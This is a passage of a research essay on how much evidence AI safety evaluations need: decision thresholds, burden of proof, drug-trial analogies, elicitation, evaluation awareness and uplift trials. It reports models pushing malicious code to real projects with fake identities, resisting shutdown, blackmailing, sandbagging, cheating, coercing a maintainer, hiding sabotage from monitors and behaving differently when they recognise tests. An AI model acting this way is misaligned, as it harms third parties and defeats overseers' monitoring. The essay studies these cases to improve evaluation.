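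The same arithmetic applies to a positive finding. Suppose the odds of danger are 1 to 150, low enough for release when L is 100. One harmful response in 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 1.54 at these harm rates, which raises the odds to about 1 to 97. The group should now hold the model back, though it is still almost 99% likely to be acceptable. An equally strong null result would reverse the decision again. The rule gives good and bad news equal weight, but sets the threshold for holding a model back at a 1% chance of danger instead of 50%.

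### Who has to prove what

In current practice, the people looking for danger often have the burden of proof. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note that developers implicitly treat a null result as grounds for release. Those who want to shift the burden to developers argue that developers know their models best and profit from releasing them, while others would bear most of the harm.

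Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls the burden of proof "sharply asymmetric" because some possible harms are irreversible. Navaie draws on aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. AI has no accident statistics or settled list of failure modes to calculate such a figure from, so Navaie adopts only the principle that evidence should be stronger when the possible harm is more severe and harder to undo. Under the proposed code, someone exploring an idea would only have to label conjectures, declare conflicts of interest and record uncertainties, while someone using a claim to justify deployment would have to meet nearly every requirement, including an independent attempt to break the result.

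Few researchers seem to meet that standard now. Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. With so few papers and only one person classifying them, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%.

Navaie also wants developers to treat any non-zero chance of catastrophe as unacceptable until they have analysed it exhaustively and reduced it. As a release rule, zero tolerance would make L infinite, so no number of harmless responses would be enough to justify release. Navaie concedes that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system. The code is therefore meant to make safety claims auditable, so that outsiders can reconstruct and challenge them.

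Barnett and Thiergart ask developers to justify the assumptions that connect a test to a conclusion. For an existing model, evaluators assume that they have thought of every relevant threat, that a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one, and that their elicitation was good enough. Forecasts about future models require further assumptions, such as a long enough gap between the first warning signs and the danger itself. Developers would publish these assumptions with their reasons, and outside experts would review them. Regulators could then stop development if the tests revealed danger or if the justification was inadequate.

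The decision rule shows how secure the assumptions must be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they fail in a way that lets a dangerous model pass the test however many prompts are run. If acceptable models almost always pass, the likelihood ratio of a null result can't fall below about 0.05. With L at 100 and even prior odds, the ratio must be 0.01 or lower, so the assumptions need to hold with a probability of at least 99%. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart ask for "very high probability".

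They think developers might meet this demand for misuse, where evaluators only have to find what an attacker could find and can use stronger elicitation than outsiders unless someone steals the weights. But they think no one can currently show that elicitation was adequate for a model acting on its own. A regulator who accepted that view and enforced the proposal strictly would have to halt high-risk development. Requiring developers to state their assumptions is a much milder measure, and a regulator could adopt it alone.

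Their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, gives an example of how badly elicitation can fail. In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of memory flaw. After another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a minimum level of ability but never a maximum. This goes too far if it means every null result is weak, even one backed by positive controls. But the example makes it hard to defend 99% confidence in any one team's elicitation.

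### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science were arguing about the same problem in the 1950s. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before the first atomic explosion, that they would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

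If Rudner is right, choosing the usual 95% confidence level is also a judgment about how serious an error would be. An evaluator who uses that level for both insults and nerve agents treats mistakes about them as equally serious, perhaps without noticing.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report only probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Tests might make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That could be enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which use people have in mind. Under this approach, AI evaluators would report how probable it is that a model is dangerous, and someone else would choose L.

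Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is right, and could be wrong about that too. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes the objection more concrete. She uses "inductive risk", the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and shows that scientists take such risks long before they have a probability to report.

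Her main example is a 1978 study at Dow Chemical in which rats received dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same liver slides on three occasions and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990, at the paper industry's request, seven pathologists settled the unclear cases by majority vote, and the state of Maine later relaxed its dioxin limits. Calling every borderline growth harmless tends to understate the risk to the public, while calling them all cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would have spread their errors more evenly, but they could recognise the high-dose rats by the visible damage to their livers.

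Someone who grades an AI model's answers faces the same choice whenever a vague reply about a pathogen might count as harmful. A decision-maker who sees only the final count of harmful answers cannot correct for that choice, so Jeffrey's division of labour works only if evaluators also report how they treated borderline cases.

Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence is enough, but not to count as evidence. An evaluator may demand more trials for a bioweapons test than for a test of rude language, but may not dismiss a harmful answer because the release date is near.

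Jeffrey's proposal also needs a prior, which brings back the dispute between the developer and the outsider. He discusses an alternative from the statistician Abraham Wald, which is to choose the procedure whose worst expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey calls this a counsel of "extreme conservatism or pessimism". Wald proved that, under weak conditions, it gives the same answer as starting from the least favourable prior, so a regulator who declines to name a prior and plans for the worst has in effect chosen a pessimistic one.

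### What drug regulators ask for

Drug regulators at first treated a lack of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Kaur recounts how disasters such as thalidomide, which caused birth defects, led regulators to demand trials large enough to support companies' claims.

A claim that a new drug is no worse than an old one needs special care, because a small or careless trial will often find no significant difference even if one is worse. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), companies should therefore choose a margin in advance, the largest disadvantage they could accept. The trial succeeds only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies on the right side of that margin. A small trial usually fails because its interval is wide. A company can use the same method for side effects, by showing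 that its drug does not increase a risk by more than an acceptable amount.

The agency also asks whether the trial could have detected a difference. A poorly run trial makes two drugs look more alike than they are, which raises the chance of wrongly declaring them equivalent but not the chance of wrongly declaring one superior. Similarly, weak elicitation in a capability evaluation can hide an ability the model has but can't give it one it lacks, so it undermines a null result far more than a positive finding. The best check in a drug trial is to include a third group of patients given a placebo. If the established drug does not beat the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, the new trial was probably not sensitive enough.

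AI developers can make the same kind of comparison. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a developer who infers that a new model is safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as two predecessors that people had used safely for over a year. The paper warns that this reasoning depends on how well the tests cover real conditions. The inference is particularly risky when the new model is more capable, since the model may have dangerous abilities that its predecessors lacked and the old benchmarks never measured. Small declines in safety can also add up. If each new model is allowed to be 10% more harmful than the last, the harm rate can more than double in eight generations.

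Regulators can also lower a standard that turns out to be too strict. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that companies show that new diabetes drugs did not unacceptably raise the risk of heart attacks and similar events. The measure was the risk ratio, the rate of these events with the drug divided by the rate without it. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8 before approval, and below 1.3 before the FDA would conclude there was no unacceptable increase. Companies could gather some of this evidence after the drug was on sale. If a trial splits its patients evenly and finds a ratio of exactly 1, it takes roughly 45 events to rule out 1.8 and 224 to rule out 1.3.

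Companies completed many of these trials, and none found an increased risk of heart attacks or other events caused by blocked blood flow. Some found a reduction. The FDA's draft guidance *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the 2008 recommendation and asked instead for a broad safety record, including at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to each drug. AI regulators would find it harder to learn this way. Heart attacks are common enough among diabetics to count, whereas years without an AI-assisted biological attack could reflect harmless models, good safeguards or a lack of capable attackers.

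### The cost of false alarms

Besides delaying research and blocking legitimate biologists, strict standards can damage evaluators' credibility. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that evaluators who make every assumption conservative when they are uncertain risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. If repeated false alarms lead officials to stop listening, each new one makes them more likely to ignore a real danger. The harm from each false alarm then grows, and a fixed L underestimates it.

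Some critics argue that a duty to prove safety amounts to a ban, because nobody knows what the proof would look like. They also worry that it would hold back careful developers while careless ones went ahead.

The worked example partly supports the first complaint. An acceptable model that causes harm on one prompt in two thousand would produce an average of 4.6 harmful responses in 9,204 prompts. It would produce none only 1% of the time, so a regulator who required zero harmful responses would reject 99% of acceptable models. A better procedure would count the harmful responses and continue testing. Each one doubles the odds that the model is dangerous, and it takes nearly 1,400 further harmless responses to cancel that increase. On average, an acceptable model would need about 30,000 prompts to bring the odds of danger down to 1 to 100.

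The difficulty comes mainly from setting the "acceptable" failure rate so close to the "dangerous" one. If an acceptable model causes harm on only one prompt in a million, 4,608 harmless responses are enough, and the model would produce that many in a row 99.5% of the time. Developers can therefore provide strong evidence of absence when dangerous models fail fairly often and acceptable ones almost never do. When even a dangerous model would fail only once in many millions of prompts, testing for this becomes impractical, and developers need evidence other than a longer test.

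### Safeguards, warnings and bans

The rule so far covers only release and delay. Developers can also add a safeguard, and Jeffrey's vaccine example suggests that each action needs its own standard of evidence.

Suppose, using invented figures, that needlessly delaying an acceptable model does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 100. A filter would prevent 80% of the harm from a dangerous model, but would lose 0.05 units of usefulness if the model was acceptable. Adding the filter is worthwhile when the odds that the model is dangerous exceed 0.05/80, or 1 to 1,600. Delaying the model instead would prevent the remaining 20 units of harm, but would lose 0.95 units more than the filter if the model was acceptable, so it is worthwhile only when the odds exceed 0.95/20, or about 1 to 21. If there were no filter, a delay would be worthwhile at odds above 1 to 100.

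Very little evidence of danger is therefore enough to justify an effective safeguard with few drawbacks, and once that safeguard is available, justifying a delay takes more evidence. This is the main argument for precautionary classification. Removing the filter would take strong evidence of safety. With even prior odds and the original harm rates, the developer would need 14,745 harmless responses. The argument depends on the filter working. If it prevented only 20% of the harm, the threshold odds for a delay would return to about 1 to 84.

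A permanent ban sacrifices all the benefits of an acceptable model. If that loss were 20 units, a ban would be better than the filter only when danger was about as likely as not. Navaie's code would also apply its strictest tier to a finding used to justify a ban, because that tier covers governance decisions as well as deployment.

Warnings are easy to issue but hard to retract. A public warning may show attackers where to look, which is why Barnett and Thiergart say developers should publish their assumptions only where this is safe. A confidential warning to a government or another developer avoids most of that risk and hurts the sender's credibility less if it proves wrong, so it can reasonably rest on weaker evidence.

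The low standard for safeguards also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. A company that publishes the weights cannot rely on a filter that users can remove, so the odds of danger have to be below 1 to 100 again. The company also cannot recall the copies if a later test shows that the model is dangerous, which is a reason to use a larger L from the start.

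## When do evaluators distrust a null result, and when an alarming one?

A well-chosen threshold still leads to a bad decision if the test result is misleading. A model may look harmless because the testers used it badly or because it recognised that it was being tested. It may look dangerous because it had memorised the answers or because the scenario gave it few other options. Running more prompts of the same kind doesn't correct these errors, so evaluators have to find out what caused the result.

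### Weak elicitation

Testers once missed most of GPT-4 Turbo's hacking ability because their tools were poor, and they still underestimate newer models. In 2026 OpenAI tripled its scores on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test, by changing two settings. OpenAI trains its models to write private reasoning before they act and to keep it throughout a task, and they run the same way in ChatGPT. When OpenAI kept the reasoning during the test too, GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time thinking before each action and did much better.

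ARC-AGI-3 does not test dangerous capabilities, but the same mistake in a biology or hacking test would have produced a reassuringly low score. OpenAI had a reason to look for the mistake because it wanted a higher score. A developer has no such incentive when a low score would clear its model for release.

Testers disagree about how much help a model should get. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, rules out set-ups that are built to solve the test or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This rule suits a contest between models, but a safety evaluator should exclude only tools that already contain the answer, because an attacker will build whatever tools help.

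### Evaluation awareness

Better tools do not help if a model holds back because it recognises the test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often recognise a test and may then give the answers evaluators expect. Small inconsistencies in a simulated environment, such as unrealistic replies from a tool, can reveal the test.

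Anthropic looks for signs that a model recognizes it is being tested, both in its internal activity and in its words. An investigator reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

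Without that estimate, evaluators can't tell how far to discount a clean audit. If a model behaves well in 100 independent audits, and recognising a test makes no difference to its behaviour, all 100 count and the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of bad conduct at about 3%. But if it recognises 43 of the audits as tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 57 show how it acts when it doesn't recognise a test, and the limit rises to about 5%. If it recognised 90, the limit would be 26%. Even these limits are too low if the model mainly recognises the audits with the strongest temptations, because the remaining audits would be easier.

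In an OpenAI experiment, changing the stated objective of a test moved GPT-6.1 Sol's score by up to 74 percentage points, according to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*. The model was the same throughout, so neither score is its "true" rate of good behaviour. The score from the wording closer to what users will write is the better guide, and very few users say what they are checking.

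### The Mythos 5 incident

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model behaved about as well in tests as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview, and better than all the company's other earlier models. Anthropic also noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal.

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with internet access and without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and used false identities to press for approval, but a human reviewer rejected the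 code. AISI's *Incident Report* describes similar conduct in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The institute found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not entirely so, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. The other five models stayed within bounds in all 44 of their runs, but each had only about nine. Nine clean runs are compatible with a model going out of bounds up to 28% of the time, so the exercise could not show that any particular one of the five was better behaved than Mythos 5.

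The test also encouraged the misconduct. Some prompts wrongly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these flawed instructions. The institute also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. But faulty prompts can't fully explain the misconduct, since the model also broke the rules in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

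Anthropic had meanwhile found similar incidents in its own testing, including one in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic acknowledged that its tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so its reassuring result did not cover that situation. A model can pass an audit without recognising that it is being tested if the audit never includes the situation that would tempt it to misbehave.

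### Better training or better test recognition?

In the institute's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how common such conduct was. They built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each of eight models went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the models stopped when they did.

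| Model | Runs that reached attempted delivery | Main reason stated for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
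| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 had looked about equal in Anthropic's pre-release tests. In this test Mythos 5 did far worse, though Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue and might have gone further in a longer one. GPT-5.5's zero deserves less trust than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if they were smaller, while Opus 5.5 mostly gave reasons that would still apply.

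Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 behave much better on this test. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may be part of the reason. Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently attribute the improvement to training, because the newer models also showed much higher evaluation awareness. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, and correctly identified that purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards.

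By a rough calculation, test awareness alone could explain the whole improvement only if Mythos 5.1 recognised almost every test. If the model had kept its predecessor's tendency to attack in 60% of runs, but always held back when it recognised a test, it would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests for its rate to fall to 0.3%. That is possible, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If it recognised fewer, something else must have improved too.

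The improvement was smaller in Anthropic's own simulation, where the task could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A model with Mythos 5's tendencies would need to recognise only about 63% of these tests to produce such a fall, so test awareness is a more plausible explanation here. A low rate on one test also may not predict a low rate on another, since the same two models attacked in at most 1% of runs in the institute's scenarios and in almost a third of runs in Anthropic's.

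Whenever the newer models took harmful action in Anthropic's simulation, they had first correctly stated that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of awareness. A model that recognises that its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, so the test understates the danger. A model that recognises only that its surroundings are simulated may behave worse because it treats the targets as unreal, in which case the test overstates the danger.

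The best evidence for the training explanation comes from an experiment in which Anthropic varied the training. It had found that Mythos 5 tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing its task. Adding more training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced this biased reasoning on an evaluation that Anthropic had kept out of training. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two released models, which differ in many ways at once. But the experiment covers only one of the faults behind the incident, and the extra exercises might also have taught the model to recognise tests.

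To separate the explanations, evaluators would need to make a test harder to recognise while keeping the temptation the same, then see whether the newer models misbehave more often. UK AISI has built a more realistic simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and is trying to make its simulations even more convincing.

### Inflated scores

Memorised answers can make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. Astra might have seen some of the flaws during training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test using flaws from the previous three months. Astra still did substantially better than Sol, so memorisation alone could not explain its high score.

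Scoring rules can affect a result as much as leaked questions. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs. Counting those runs as successes gave an estimate above 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, Research & Development World reports.

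METR's time horizon estimates for the model included 13 hours and 270 hours. Someone could have quoted just one of these to play down the result or raise alarm, but METR called none of its figures robust. The time horizon result was inconclusive, and METR did not treat it as either an alarm or an all-clear. It relied partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

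Evaluators may also distrust an alarming result from a simulation if the model recognized that the scenario was fake. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported that Astra had attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute's later investigation found that Astra had correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so the 32% attack rate in the table may not be the rate at which Astra would attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replay of the July incident because they could not be confident in the results.

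They still recommend treating misconduct as important evidence when a model has said that nothing is real. Mythos 5 made such statements about a real person while attacking that person's project. A model that mistakes the real world for a simulation is dangerous, and testers cannot observe that mistake in a simulation because the same statement is correct there. This justifies taking the finding seriously, but not treating the 32% as a forecast.

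### Anecdotes and missing controls

The most detailed criticism of alarming results concerns claims about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that people did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare the evidence for scheming with 1960s and 1970s research on whether apes could learn language. They worked at the AI Security Institute, whose own tests produced the Mythos 5 case a year later.

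Researchers who studied language in apes had striking anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe, who knew 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to show that apes could use language, later recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. When he counted the signs, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right ones. Nim's long strings of signs mostly repeated its demands for an orange.

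Summerfield and colleagues find similar stories in AI safety. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, which could not browse. Outsiders cannot check how much the researcher's hints contributed to the lie, because the prompts and transcript are not public.

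Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about controls is more serious, since counting cases doesn't answer it. In one study of sandbagging, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and the models did, as one would expect from models that follow instructions. Another study reported models cheating at chess. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones.

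They also object to scenarios that seem designed to make the model misbehave. In one well-known experiment, a model playing an office assistant blackmailed an employee over an affair. The experiment's designers acknowledged that they had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. Nobody would consider the model a threat to humanity for wavering between the two, though many scheming experiments have the same structure.

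This criticism applies much more to claims about what models tend to do than to claims about what they can do. One real case of a model deceiving someone shows that it can, however contrived the scenario, but is almost no evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary work. The sandbagging study likewise shows that a model can fake a poor score, which evaluators need to know, but not that it would do so unprompted. Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they do not claim that it is impossible or even unlikely.

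### The shutdown dispute

A 2025 dispute centred on a missing control of this kind. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to let themselves be shut down. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when the instructions explicitly forbade it. Many people saw this as an early sign of self-preservation.

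The models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept being shut down. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether this ambiguity caused the models to resist shutdown. When the researchers stated plainly that shutting down took priority over finishing, the resistance disappeared. A clearer statement of priorities should not have been enough to stop models that were trying to survive. Palisade responded with further experiments in which some newer models still interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, so ambiguity may not explain every case.

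A model that disables its off switch to finish some math problems is a hazard even if self-preservation plays no part. The explanation still matters because it determines the remedy. If ambiguous instructions caused the behavior, developers can write better ones, but a drive to survive would call for different training and much closer control.

In a similar experiment from the Mythos 5 investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted its malicious code. The model continued from a summary of earlier work, to which they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually stated, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it carried on with the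 task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

They then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A direct prohibition therefore prevented most of the attacks, as the ambiguity explanation predicts, while facts about the victim prevented none. With so few samples, the true attack rate under the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The result might also have differed had the prohibition been in the user's instructions, where such limits normally go.

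None of this suggests self-preservation. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the assigned task in the incidents it investigated, and Järviniemi and colleagues also think the most likely motive was to complete the task. The July case includes the deception in Summerfield and colleagues' definition, but probably not the separate, misaligned goal.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

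The objection to contrived scenarios has become weaker since 2025, because models have now misbehaved towards real people in situations no researcher had scripted. Anthropic cites a case in which a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used piece of software, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution. The agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision. The institute regards the July incident as the first time it had seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. These cases show that such conduct happens outside contrived scenarios, but its rate is unknown because nobody has counted the comparable tasks in which agents behaved well.

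The later studies also have better controls. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected Mythos 5 of "motivated reasoning", the sort of description that Summerfield and colleagues warn against, so they checked whether the model was merely bad at judging evidence. If it were, it should make mistakes in both directions. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real and counted them in the models' answers. Every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also used more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern.

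Anthropic ran a similar control for the incident in its own tests, showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence without the preceding task. These copies were much more likely to read the evidence as a sign of a real system than the model had been during the incident. In both experiments, having a task to finish was associated with a biased reading of the evidence, though neither experiment establishes what, if anything, the model "believed".

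### Different uses for the same checks

Repeating a test strengthens an alarming result more than a null one. If the misconduct recurs, it was not a fluke. Repeating a test that found nothing adds trials but leaves the same blind spots, so it is better to use a different method. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This null result is more credible partly because the scan also detected the four known incidents, which served as a positive control.

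Evaluators can check an alarming result by running a control in which the worrying explanation could not apply, such as the dessert version of a shutdown test. If the model behaves the same way in the control, the alarm was probably false. In capability evaluations, the equivalent control is a set of new questions, which the model cannot have memorised.

Evaluators also change the prompt in opposite directions. After a null result, they should push the model harder and remove signs that it is being tested. After an alarming one, they should remove the pressure and state the limits clearly. Either approach can be misused to get a preferred answer. Someone who tries twenty wordings can exaggerate the danger by reporting only the most alarming result, or hide it by reporting only the mildest. When evaluators test conduct, they should report the rate under every wording they tried. Otherwise,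 GPT-6.1 Sol's 74-point range would let them choose almost any conclusion.

Reading transcripts helps evaluators check both null and alarming results. A transcript can show that a model failed because a tool was broken, that it passed after remarking that it was in a test, or that an apparent attack was a misunderstanding. But evaluators can trust a model's own statements too much. In July 2026 Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. The company later withdrew that account, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs from the model's words alone.

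Automated monitors make the same mistake. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it would have accepted the model's reasoning that no real harm was occurring. Other models' reasoning may not match what they tell the user. In UK AISI tests that started with sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview presented its work as harmless in 65% of the cases in which it reasoned about the sabotage and actively continued it, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models. An evaluator who read only its reports to the user would have recorded many of these cases as null results. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

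## What happens when trials with people find a small or uncertain effect?

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same task. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use the model. Ideally, the people grading the work do not know which group produced it. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' results probably comes from the model.

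Researchers usually ask first whether the difference is statistically significant, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the model had no effect. A result that isn't significant is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a large one, and the 95% confidence interval shows how large. To clear a model, a developer needs the upper end of that interval to be below the smallest effect it would consider worrying, much as drug companies have to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one.

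Small trials often miss real effects. With 25 people in each group, a test that checks only for gains has about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), but about a 40% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 standard deviations.

Testing many outcomes, by contrast, makes false alarms more likely. If a model has no effect and researchers make 50 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, they have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Bonferroni's correction reduces this risk by lowering the threshold for each comparison to 0.1%, but it also lowers the chance of detecting that gain of 0.7 standard deviations from 80% to roughly 25%.

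In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's tests, the correction made it harder to conclude that a model was safe. Uplift trials start from the opposite assumption, that the model makes no difference, so the correction makes it harder to conclude that the model poses a risk.

### The GPT-4 study and its footnote

This side effect of the correction caused a public dispute over OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each half, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. All participants had five hours to answer five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Outside experts graded the answers from 1 to 10.

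With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. The biologists used a version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent time trying to get round its refusals. The students' results may therefore understate how much an unrestricted model would help them.

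OpenAI made 50 comparisons (five measures on five tasks in two groups of people) and found none significant after a Bonferroni correction. It noted in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, because it would not have needed the correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the result in this footnote should have been the main finding. Researchers need the correction when they search through many outcomes without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with a single test. He also pointed out that a trial with 25 people per group cannot prove that a model has no effect.

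Marcus is right that one main question needs only one test, but that test is most convincing if researchers commit to it before they see the data. He himself called for a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test. Some of his other evidence is weaker. On one task, 4 of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Marcus calls this a fourfold increase, but chance would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time, and he picked this comparison from ten.

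He also notes that on each of the five tasks, more biologists reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. He compares this to five coin tosses all landing heads, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the five results are not independent, because the same people did every task. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain better biologists, it would tend to lead on all of them.

OpenAI found no statistically significant effect but still thought the unrestricted GPT-4 might help experts find information about biological threats. It observed that standard statistics guard mainly against false alarms, although missing a danger could do far more harm. It concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift", but "at most" is a claim about the upper end of the confidence interval, which a significance test does not establish.

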